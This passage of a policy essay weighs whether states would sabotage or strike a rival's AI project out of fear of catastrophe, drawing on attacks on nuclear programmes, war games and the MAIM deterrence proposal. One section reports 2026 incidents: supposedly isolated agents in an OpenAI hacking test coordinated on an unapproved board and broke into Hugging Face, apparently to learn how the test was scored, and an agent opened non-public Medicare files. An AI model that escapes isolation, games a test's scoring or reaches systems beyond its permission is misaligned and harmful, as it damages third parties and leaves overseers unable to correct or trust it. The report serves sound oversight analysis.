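Enforcement looks especially difficult between the two leading members, the United States and China, because they would at first be the only members of the Executive Council. Either could attack the other's data centres without the council's prior permission, and the two would then have to review the attack together. A country outside the treaty would have made no promise not to retaliate.

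Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such a treaty. For now, the proposal is mainly useful as an example of what a state might have to accept to convince others that it was using force only against the danger.

### Objections

Many experts doubt that the danger is large enough to justify such measures. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI does or doesn't pose a large risk to humanity's survival. They also report that James Fearon asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. They answer that something hard to imagine may still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Scher and colleagues add that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely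 disasters, for example in the nuclear industry.

These replies make a good case for caution by B but a weaker one for an attack by A, because a war could also be a catastrophe and uncertainty about the danger makes mistakes more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to suffer sabotage if any rival thinks its risk unacceptable, so the most alarmed government may decide for everyone. If five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe project to be intolerably dangerous, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41 per cent.

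MIRI notes that deep uncertainty could make leaders more cautious, but could also lead them to assume the worst and take risks to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely, for now, to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This may lead them to neglect safety, but it also makes a preventive war less likely.

A second difficulty is that A may use the danger as a pretext for a strike meant to preserve its lead. Protecting humanity sounds better than staying ahead, and the same strike could serve both purposes. Because the argument covers both loss of control and misuse, A can cite whichever its audience finds more acceptable. A's leaders may not be sure which fear motivates them most.

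Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have criticised threats to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival that threatens to disrupt it is defending itself. This reply justifies acting out of fear that a rival will dominate, but it doesn't show that a state which claims to fear loss of control really fears it.

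A's conduct would be better evidence. If A mainly feared the danger, it would probably warn B before attacking, object to equally risky projects in allied countries, and limit its own. It should also be willing to leave B alone if B adopts reliable safeguards, even if B keeps its lead. A state that destroys only its strongest competitor's laboratory and then speeds up its own work is probably acting from the power motive. But even if A's motive is selfish, B's system could be as unsafe as A claims.

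An attack may also increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. It mentions exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. If B loses a year and then skips safety tests to make up the time, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 10 to 15 per cent. A would then be worse off even if the attack had no other bad consequences for it. Tampering that B doesn't notice could also make its system less predictable.

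There is little direct evidence of how likely this is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflicts outside the great powers make loss of control more harmful, because people are more likely to deploy systems they cannot properly control, or give them dangerous powers, when mistakes are hard to detect and correct. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses. A strike on a great power's laboratory could create similar pressures, but that is even more speculative.

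Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to have the opposite effect if states tie them to especially risky methods, such as intelligence recursion. B would then have a reason to choose safer methods, and protecting a risky project from attack would use money B could have spent on research. This is plausible as long as A can tell the methods apart and keeps its promise to leave safer projects alone. If A attacks because of poor intelligence, or because it fears B's lead however B achieves it, B has less reason to think careful work will protect it next time.

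## What attacks on nuclear programmes show about motives and results

States have attacked foreign nuclear programmes, or planned to, since the Second World War. Historians can now read some of the private papers behind these decisions, so they can study whether leaders feared a rival's strength or its recklessness, and whether attacking helped.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. British commandos made the first attempt in 1942, at a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. They failed, but the Allies kept attacking the plant, and a bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. Many later attacks also happened during wars, such as the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s. Wartime attacks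 are weak evidence about whether A, which is at peace with B, should start a conflict, and only a handful of attacks took place outside a war.

### China, 1963–64

The fullest records concern an attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered but never carried out. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified American documents to trace the debate in Washington over China's first atomic bomb. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable".

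Kennedy had both motives. He expressed the power motive when he told his National Security Council that China would be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s onwards and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. But he and his advisers also considered China's leaders less responsible than the Soviet Union's about the risk of nuclear war. CIA analysts also had a worry similar to A's fear of many holders. They expected other countries to copy China, and thought that each new nuclear state would make "irrational and desperate action" more likely.

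Accounts differ on how close Kennedy came to ordering an attack on the Chinese facilities. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk, and at least one historian thinks the president had no specific action in mind. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy them. Documents show that in April 1963 the military chiefs listed measures ranging from diplomacy and sabotage to a naval blockade, air strikes and a small nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union took part or at least approved. In December they finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

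Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, since countries without them shouted loudest.

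American intelligence about the targets was poor. China made its first bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, but the CIA assumed that it would use plutonium and believed that a plant at Baotou contained the necessary reactor. Baotou had no such reactor. American analysts thought the Lanzhou plant was far from ready, but it produced its first suitable material in January 1964. Kennedy discussed landing 300 to 500 commandos from Taiwan at Baotou, though he doubted that their planes would get through. Even a successful raid there in 1964 would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

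US forecasts of the date of China's first nuclear test were at times too early and at times too late. In February 1961, Air Force planners warned that China might test a bomb late that year (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). In August 1964 the CIA expected no test before the end of the year, but China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to change official thinking. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to remain cautious. The following April he examined the case for an attack, which would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But it would delay China by only four or five years, and China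 would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States didn't know where all of China's nuclear facilities were, so even a large attack might miss important ones.

George Rathjens, an arms control official, was not convinced. He objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, but by then China had already tested its bomb.

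On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed to let the test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if war broke out for another reason, or if the Soviet Union joined in. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action. Johnson was also running in the November election as the candidate of peace.

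After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not launch a wave of attacks on its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that the cautious analysts had judged China much more accurately than Kennedy had. One good outcome doesn't prove that waiting was safe, but Kennedy had called for action before anyone had systematically studied what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve.

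### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israel's air force destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that "another Holocaust would have happened". Fuhrmann notes that Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made the threat more believable to Israeli officials. Begin feared that an enemy would deliberately use a bomb to destroy his country, which is closer to a fear of misuse than to a fear of losing influence or of an accident.

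The raid went almost perfectly. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian and under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics argue that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and that if Iraq had tried to make it, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

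Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical method. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon ten years later. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam increased both the number of scientists and the funding tenfold.

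This history does not provide a reliable estimate of how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Israel may have gained several years if Saddam would have used Osirak for a bomb anyway, but the raid may have brought the danger closer if he had not yet decided to build one. It led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme hidden from them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed some because it didn't know they existed or where they were.

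Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls this outcome the preventive war paradox: an attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less secure. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is a better example of success. The reactor was not yet running, and Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have started again, which shows that Iraq's response was not inevitable.

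### Stuxnet

Sabotage offered a way to slow a nuclear programme without bombing it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012, after interviewing officials from several countries, that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. Neither country has ever officially admitted making it.

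The attackers did not acknowledge the operation, so they gave no public reason for it. According to Sanger, President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to both war and an Iranian bomb. American officials also hoped the sabotage would persuade Israel, an ally, not to launch an air strike, which would have been a more dangerous form of preventive action.

The Stuxnet worm made Iranian centrifuges fail while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual, and engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts and their own mistakes. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from a few months to two years. The higher estimates came from officials in the government that had reportedly ordered the attack. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing during 2010.

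Iran repaired the damage and installed more machines. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on American banks that began in 2011, though the link to Stuxnet is an inference. The worm also spread from Natanz to computers around the world, where anyone could study it. Its makers could not recall those copies, and B would be equally unable to recall stolen weights.

### Iran since June 2025

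A 2015 agreement with the major powers limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, a short technical step from 60. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this stock would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. Iran denies wanting one.

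On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. These dates come from the Persian text of a November 2026 IAEA report, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel and the United States both said they were preventing an Iranian bomb. Their private deliberations are still secret, so nobody can yet compare their stated reasons with their real ones, as historians can for 1963.

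President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2025 the American defence department estimated that they had delayed it by one to two years, while its intelligence agency had suggested a few months in a leaked early assessment. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear sites. Trump again said the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Intense fighting died down in April, but there was still no settlement by November.

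The attackers cannot show that the strikes destroyed Iran's uranium, whatever damage they did to buildings. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not establish the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

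Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that the IAEA has never inspected. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit just as the Israeli attack began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

The attacks also ended most outside monitoring of the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran later allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but none to the bombed ones. It now argues that it need not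 accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. A senior Iranian official has said that the country will not give up any of its enriched uranium.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran diverted material to a weapon. It has not found that Iran did so, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb. The strikes may therefore have gained time. But without inspections the attackers cannot be sure how much, and they may have to keep attacking based on guesses.

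*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief in the journal *International Security*, similarly concludes that attacks on nuclear programmes may stop them for a time. But if the target already has advanced nuclear skills, an attack can push the work into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Which programmes states attack

Four cases are too few to show what usually leads a state to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of the question. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They tested what distinguished these cases from the many in which a state left a foreign programme alone.

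The main predictors of an attack are a history of violent conflict between the two states and a highly authoritarian government in the state seeking the bomb. The study's theory also includes differences in foreign policy interests. The study found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept severe consequences when they feel threatened enough.

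Fuhrmann's survey, which continues past 2000, describes only a little over a dozen attacks and roughly ten serious plans that governments dropped. Even with so few cases, the result for past conflict is fairly firm. The estimate in the journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) is nearly three times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the calculation with the original data and got the same number. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the model left out something important.

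The finding about military and political risks is less convincing. India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected a severe political reaction, although he thought the mission would be easy. The United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because of the military risks. The data set includes plans as well as attacks, so a government that drops a plan because of such risks still counts as a case. The study is therefore better evidence of what makes leaders want to attack than of what stops them.

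The predictors of attack fit a fear of particular governments better than a fear of the technology. Fuhrmann points out that every state attacked while it had no nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered or built the bomb. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, but Israel did not attack it, partly because the two had never fought a major war. During the Gulf War, the American national security adviser Brent Scowcroft thought Saddam's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

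When these leaders worried about recklessness, they feared that a ruler might decide to use the weapon, not that his engineers might lose control of it. If states treat AI in the same way, A will be much quicker to attack an old enemy with an authoritarian government than an equally careless ally. Past wars and the type of government don't show how well a laboratory tests its systems, so A might attack a fairly safe project and tolerate a more dangerous one.

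The statistics also come from attacks on states without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. Governments have considered attacking nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did in 1969 during border fighting with China, five years after it had refused to help the Americans. But the only attempted attack on such a state in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during a war and missed. This record supports the low estimates of the chance of an open attack between the leading AI powers, though it is weaker evidence about covert sabotage.

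### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Bombing a facility does not destroy what its staff know, whether they work on nuclear technology or AI. Robert Johnson expected China's scientists to rebuild after an attack, and Iraq's scientists did more work after the raid than before it. If A destroyed B's data centre, B's engineers would still know how they had trained their model.

Rebuilding might even be easier in AI. China would have needed about as much uranium for a bomb in 1968 as in 1964. But if better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, B would need only one sixty-fourth as much to train the same model after a four-year delay. It could use a much smaller data centre, which would be easier to hide.

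The number of targets also matters. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, while Iran had several. An AI project with all its chips in one place would be easier to destroy than one spread over several countries. A would also face Kennedy's problem of finding the right building. If B responded by shutting out foreign visitors and hiding its research, A would lose the evidence it needs to judge whether B's work is safe.

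The comparison fails for theft because uranium, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Iran's missing stock would make about ten bombs in total, so if ten groups divided it equally, each would have enough for roughly one, and Iran would have none left. Ten groups that copied B's model weights would each have the whole model, and B would still have it too.

This difference also affects what guards and inspectors can do. They can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, and the Nunn–Lugar programme could reduce the danger of theft after the Cold War by helping to lock up former Soviet material. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a check for missing material would not reveal the theft. Burying Iran's uranium under rubble would keep it from everyone, at least for a while, but bombing B's copy of the weights would leave the thieves' copies intact.

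The nuclear record also provides very little evidence about loss of control. A bomb has no goals and does not improve itself, and even fears about the security of Pakistan's arsenal have not led another state to attack it. Robert Johnson recommended living with a Chinese bomb because he expected American power to deter China's leaders from using it. A could likewise expect threats of retaliation to restrain B's government, and perhaps another government that stole the model, but not an AI system that no government controlled.

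## Whether governments are alarmed enough to act

The danger motive depends on what leaders believe about the danger, which may differ from what their experts tell them. Kennedy worried about a weapon whose effects the world had seen at Hiroshima, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligent AI. A leader who thinks such an AI is impossible will not risk much to stop a rival from building one.

Suppose A's experts warn that B's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost A 100 points, and that covert sabotage would halve that chance. If they are right, sabotage is worth 5 points to A, well above the 2 points it would cost. But A's president thinks there is only a one in five chance that the experts are right, and that otherwise there is no danger at all. For her the sabotage is worth 1 point, so she leaves B alone. If *b* is her confidence in the warning, the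 earlier condition for an attack becomes

*b*(*q* − *q*′)*L* > *C*.

In this example, she would have to be more than 40 per cent confident before she ordered the sabotage.

### Why leaders may not believe the warnings

Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it is still theoretical, because they have no experience of such a system and no concrete evidence that anyone can build one.

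Experts disagree, so a leader who would rather not act can find well-qualified people to support her. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043, and the other 60 per cent thought it less likely.

Rendall and colleagues warn that governments and companies may become complacent if developers appear to have made AI safe. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail. B's system might behave well for years, and A's leaders could take that as proof that their experts had exaggerated the danger.

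Governments' actions give some indication of how alarmed they are. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It also suggests that the country is not close to attacking Chinese AI projects, since it would be odd to sell a rival chips for a project it planned to destroy. Still, one part of a government may approve sales for commercial reasons while another plans for worst-case scenarios.

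The alarm American leaders express in public is mostly about China's power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers wanted. In early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all recently hired federal employees, a group that included most of the government's AI specialists.

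Some of the fear of China may come from companies that profit from it. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the government does and has an interest in policies that favour competition. Such lobbying strengthens the power motive but probably does less to strengthen the danger motive, because a company that stressed the risk of losing control would invite questions about its own laboratory.

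### When the danger becomes visible

Rendall and colleagues make an exception to their doubt for an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that intelligence recursion could produce. They think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it became evident that a rival's leading AI systems were going through one. They are writing about the fear of domination, but the same evidence would also strengthen the danger motive.

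The effect on A's calculation could be large. Suppose the evidence convinces A's president that the warning is 90 per cent likely to be right, and her experts now put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent. They think a missile strike would reduce it to 10 per cent but do A 20 points of harm, mostly because of the risk of nuclear war. The strike's expected benefit is now 27 points, which exceeds that harm. When the chance of catastrophe was only 10 per cent, even complete confidence in the warning would not have justified a strike. A government could therefore go from ignoring the danger to considering open force without trying milder measures first.

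Whether a government is alarmed enough to act depends on whether an intelligence explosion is evident to it. Rendall and colleagues say that the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI agents now do much of the programming in AI development. If the process speeds up gradually, it may not become obvious on any single day. The later stages would happen inside a rival's laboratory, largely out of the government's sight. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of them imprecise and often wrong.

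So the leaders who are hardest to convince may be convinced only when A has the least time to warn B or negotiate. But an intelligence explosion that nobody outside B's laboratory can see will not lead to an attack, however dangerous it is.

### What the intelligence services already watch

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate how closely governments follow AI. They wrote in 2025, before Rendall and colleagues published their article, but they were answering critics with similar doubts about the foresight of states. They point out that it takes little for intelligence services to spy on a rival's AI development, or for military cyber units to prepare attacks on its data centres. Both do this kind of work even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many American national security analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and that we should assume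 Chinese analysts are just as alert.

This is a good reason to expect A to have options ready if its leaders become alarmed, but a weaker reason to expect them to use those options. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never seriously consider. The United States planned an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and never carried it out.

In that case, the president was more alarmed than some of his officials. With AI, worried analysts could instead be writing reports for a president who doesn't believe them. We can therefore learn little from the nuclear record about how quickly such warnings would reach the president.

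Hendrycks and Khoja make clear that the claim about Chinese analysts is an assumption. Rendall and colleagues note that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. This doesn't show that its analysts are unconcerned, because China could be watching American laboratories anxiously without racing them.

Even an alert government may have poor information. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The CIA was wrong even about which buildings existed at Baotou, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what software is running inside.

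Talk of using force has nevertheless become more open. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on how the United States should prepare for AGI. CNAS (2026) recommends competing with China while cooperating where possible, and notes that the prospects for diplomacy had improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May. But Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry response in a state-run Chinese newspaper, says the report also discusses military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. It adds that the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, conceded that such options could cause severe tensions and increase the danger of military escalation.

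In an editorial, Global Times called talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The newspaper's editorials are not official statements of the Chinese government, and in this one it was describing a report that it wanted to discredit. Still, the editorial shows that people in Beijing notice when Americans discuss such attacks. Global Times said the purpose of the strikes was to keep China from winning, which is the power motive. If an American government later attacked a Chinese laboratory because it truly feared an accident, it would have trouble convincing the editorial's readers that this was the reason.

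### AI agents that broke into other people's systems

Two incidents in 2026 gave governments some of the concrete evidence that Rendall and colleagues say they lack.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

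The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. For about a week, the company could not have corrected the agents because it didn't know what they had done. This was a loss of control in the broad sense, though it was brief and far from catastrophic.

In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News reported it in September 2026 (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*), after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.

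In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating OpenAI and other AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that inquiry wasn't a response to it.

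An inquiry is much milder than sabotage, but the Hugging Face case doesn't show how governments would treat a dangerous foreign project. OpenAI is an American company, so the United States can question its managers, fine it or regulate it, whereas a government has none of these powers over a rival country's laboratory.

The Medicare case comes closer. An AI system from another country got into an Australian government website. Australia is a close ally of the United States and has little reason to fear American domination, so any alarm it felt would be about the danger. But the harm was tiny compared with the catastrophes that might justify preventive action. *L* in the calculation above would be close to zero, so even a government that completely believed the warnings would have no reason to attack anyone over the files.

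Neither incident involved a rival, and a government might react differently if one did. Suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory had got into an American health system. American investigators would have to find out which laboratory the agents came from and whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. China might say that it was an accident, as OpenAI could say about its own agents, but Washington would have little reason to believe it. Since past conflict between two states is one of the best predictors of attacks on nuclear programmes, Washington might well treat an accident as a deliberate attack. It would then be responding to presumed Chinese hostility, and the real problem, a laboratory that couldn't control its agents, might get less attention.

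The incidents have not obviously changed the American president's mind. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president, according to a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite. His remark is what one would expect if small accidents do little to make leaders think large ones are more likely. But Trump's public remarks don't show what his intelligence services had told him, or what he had asked them to prepare.

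### What war games add

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project out of fear, so researchers have asked people to role-play governments facing that decision.

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study this question. Players represent the United States and China, which compete to develop AI and may use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile means against each other's projects. RAND wants to learn when competitors resort to preventive action, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) presents initial observations and hypotheses from the first plays. It describes the attacker's aim as securing a lead or keeping the other side from reaching AGI first. Breakwater therefore mainly tests the power motive,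 though its question about beliefs also applies to action driven by fear of loss of control and misuse.

MIRI cites the exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027 as evidence that sabotage only slows AI projects. David Abecassis, who described them for MIRI, had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development altogether. He calls this a limited sample and does not say how many games it includes.

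These exercises suggest that people playing governments are willing to use covert sabotage. Abecassis asks why, apart from American export controls, the United States and China do not already appear to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Real leaders may be less alarmed than the players, who know from the start that the game is about superintelligence. Or some sabotage may already be happening, and the victims have mistaken it for bad luck.

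Other RAND games show how hard it could be to react to a real loss of control. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players act as senior American officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran four two-turn games, each with different participants. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. OpenAI's week of ignorance in July 2026 suggests that this was realistic.

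RAND ran seven two-hour Societal Warfare games in the same series between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China uses propaganda to exploit American anger about AI's effects on jobs and safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games, the players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The games suggest that an attacker could hide behind genuine public opposition to AI, which would make covert sabotage less risky. They are not evidence that China would carry out such attacks, because the attacks were scripted.

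*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. If governments know so little about a company they can talk to, A is likely to know even less about a laboratory in a rival state.

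It is unclear how much can be concluded from such games. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, most of the supposedly analytic war games its authors reviewed did not properly measure whether their results could be due to chance. Few had enough control games for comparison, and it was hard to tell how much the players' backgrounds had influenced the outcome.

Small samples alone leave much doubt about how often sabotage would stop AI development. If it failed in ten out of ten independent games, its true success rate in such games could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With four games, the figure is 53 per cent. Games run by the same people with the same rules are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

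The result about sabotage has another problem, which running more games would not fix. Players decide whether to attack, but the rules or an umpire determine what the attack achieves. If the designers believe that sabotage only causes delays, it will only cause delays in every game they run. Abecassis's observation is therefore better evidence about players' choices than about the physical effects of sabotage.

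Researchers could test the danger motive more directly with a game in which every group faces the same rival with the same lead in AI, but half are told that the rival's laboratory is careful and half that it is careless. If the second half attacked more often, the difference would be due to fear of an accident or misuse. Researchers would need about 90 games in each half to reliably detect a rise in attacks from 30 to 50 per cent of games. At two hours a game, that is about 360 hours of play, and it would be difficult to find enough former officials. The game also would not test whether a real president would believe that a rival's laboratory was careless, because the players would be told that it was.

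## Deterrence by mutual sabotage and its critics

Players in the war games readily sabotaged each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect real governments to do the same, and think the prospect of sabotage could stop the most dangerous projects from starting. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the leaders of A and B each know that if they make a bid for dominance, the other side will damage their project before it succeeds.

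The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had a good reason to strike first. But A threatens to act early enough that B never gets the system, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### How the threat is supposed to work

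A responds when B crosses a red line, a limit that A has said it will enforce. The main example is intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's research, in which AI only assists people. According to MIRI, the appendix to the original proposal also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities, so a red line could concern misuse as well as loss of control.

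A starts with the milder actions on the escalation ladder, such as covert sabotage, and moves to more violent ones only if those fail. David Abecassis argues in his essay for MIRI that proceeding in steps lets B back down at any point and lets A, which doesn't know how well the milder measures will work, find out before it tries harsher ones.

If A fears B's power, stealing B's model weights could also be a step on the ladder. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a rival could stay competitive by stealing a superintelligence, which would leave nobody dominant. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But if A fears an accident, it should leave theft off its ladder, because theft doesn't slow B's project and creates another copy of the model that could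 cause an accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because it can arise without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage is possible because current AI projects rely on hardware that costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that a developer can't easily hide it underground. Most laboratories also have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead.

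The default could still be very unstable, so Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend several measures to make it safer:

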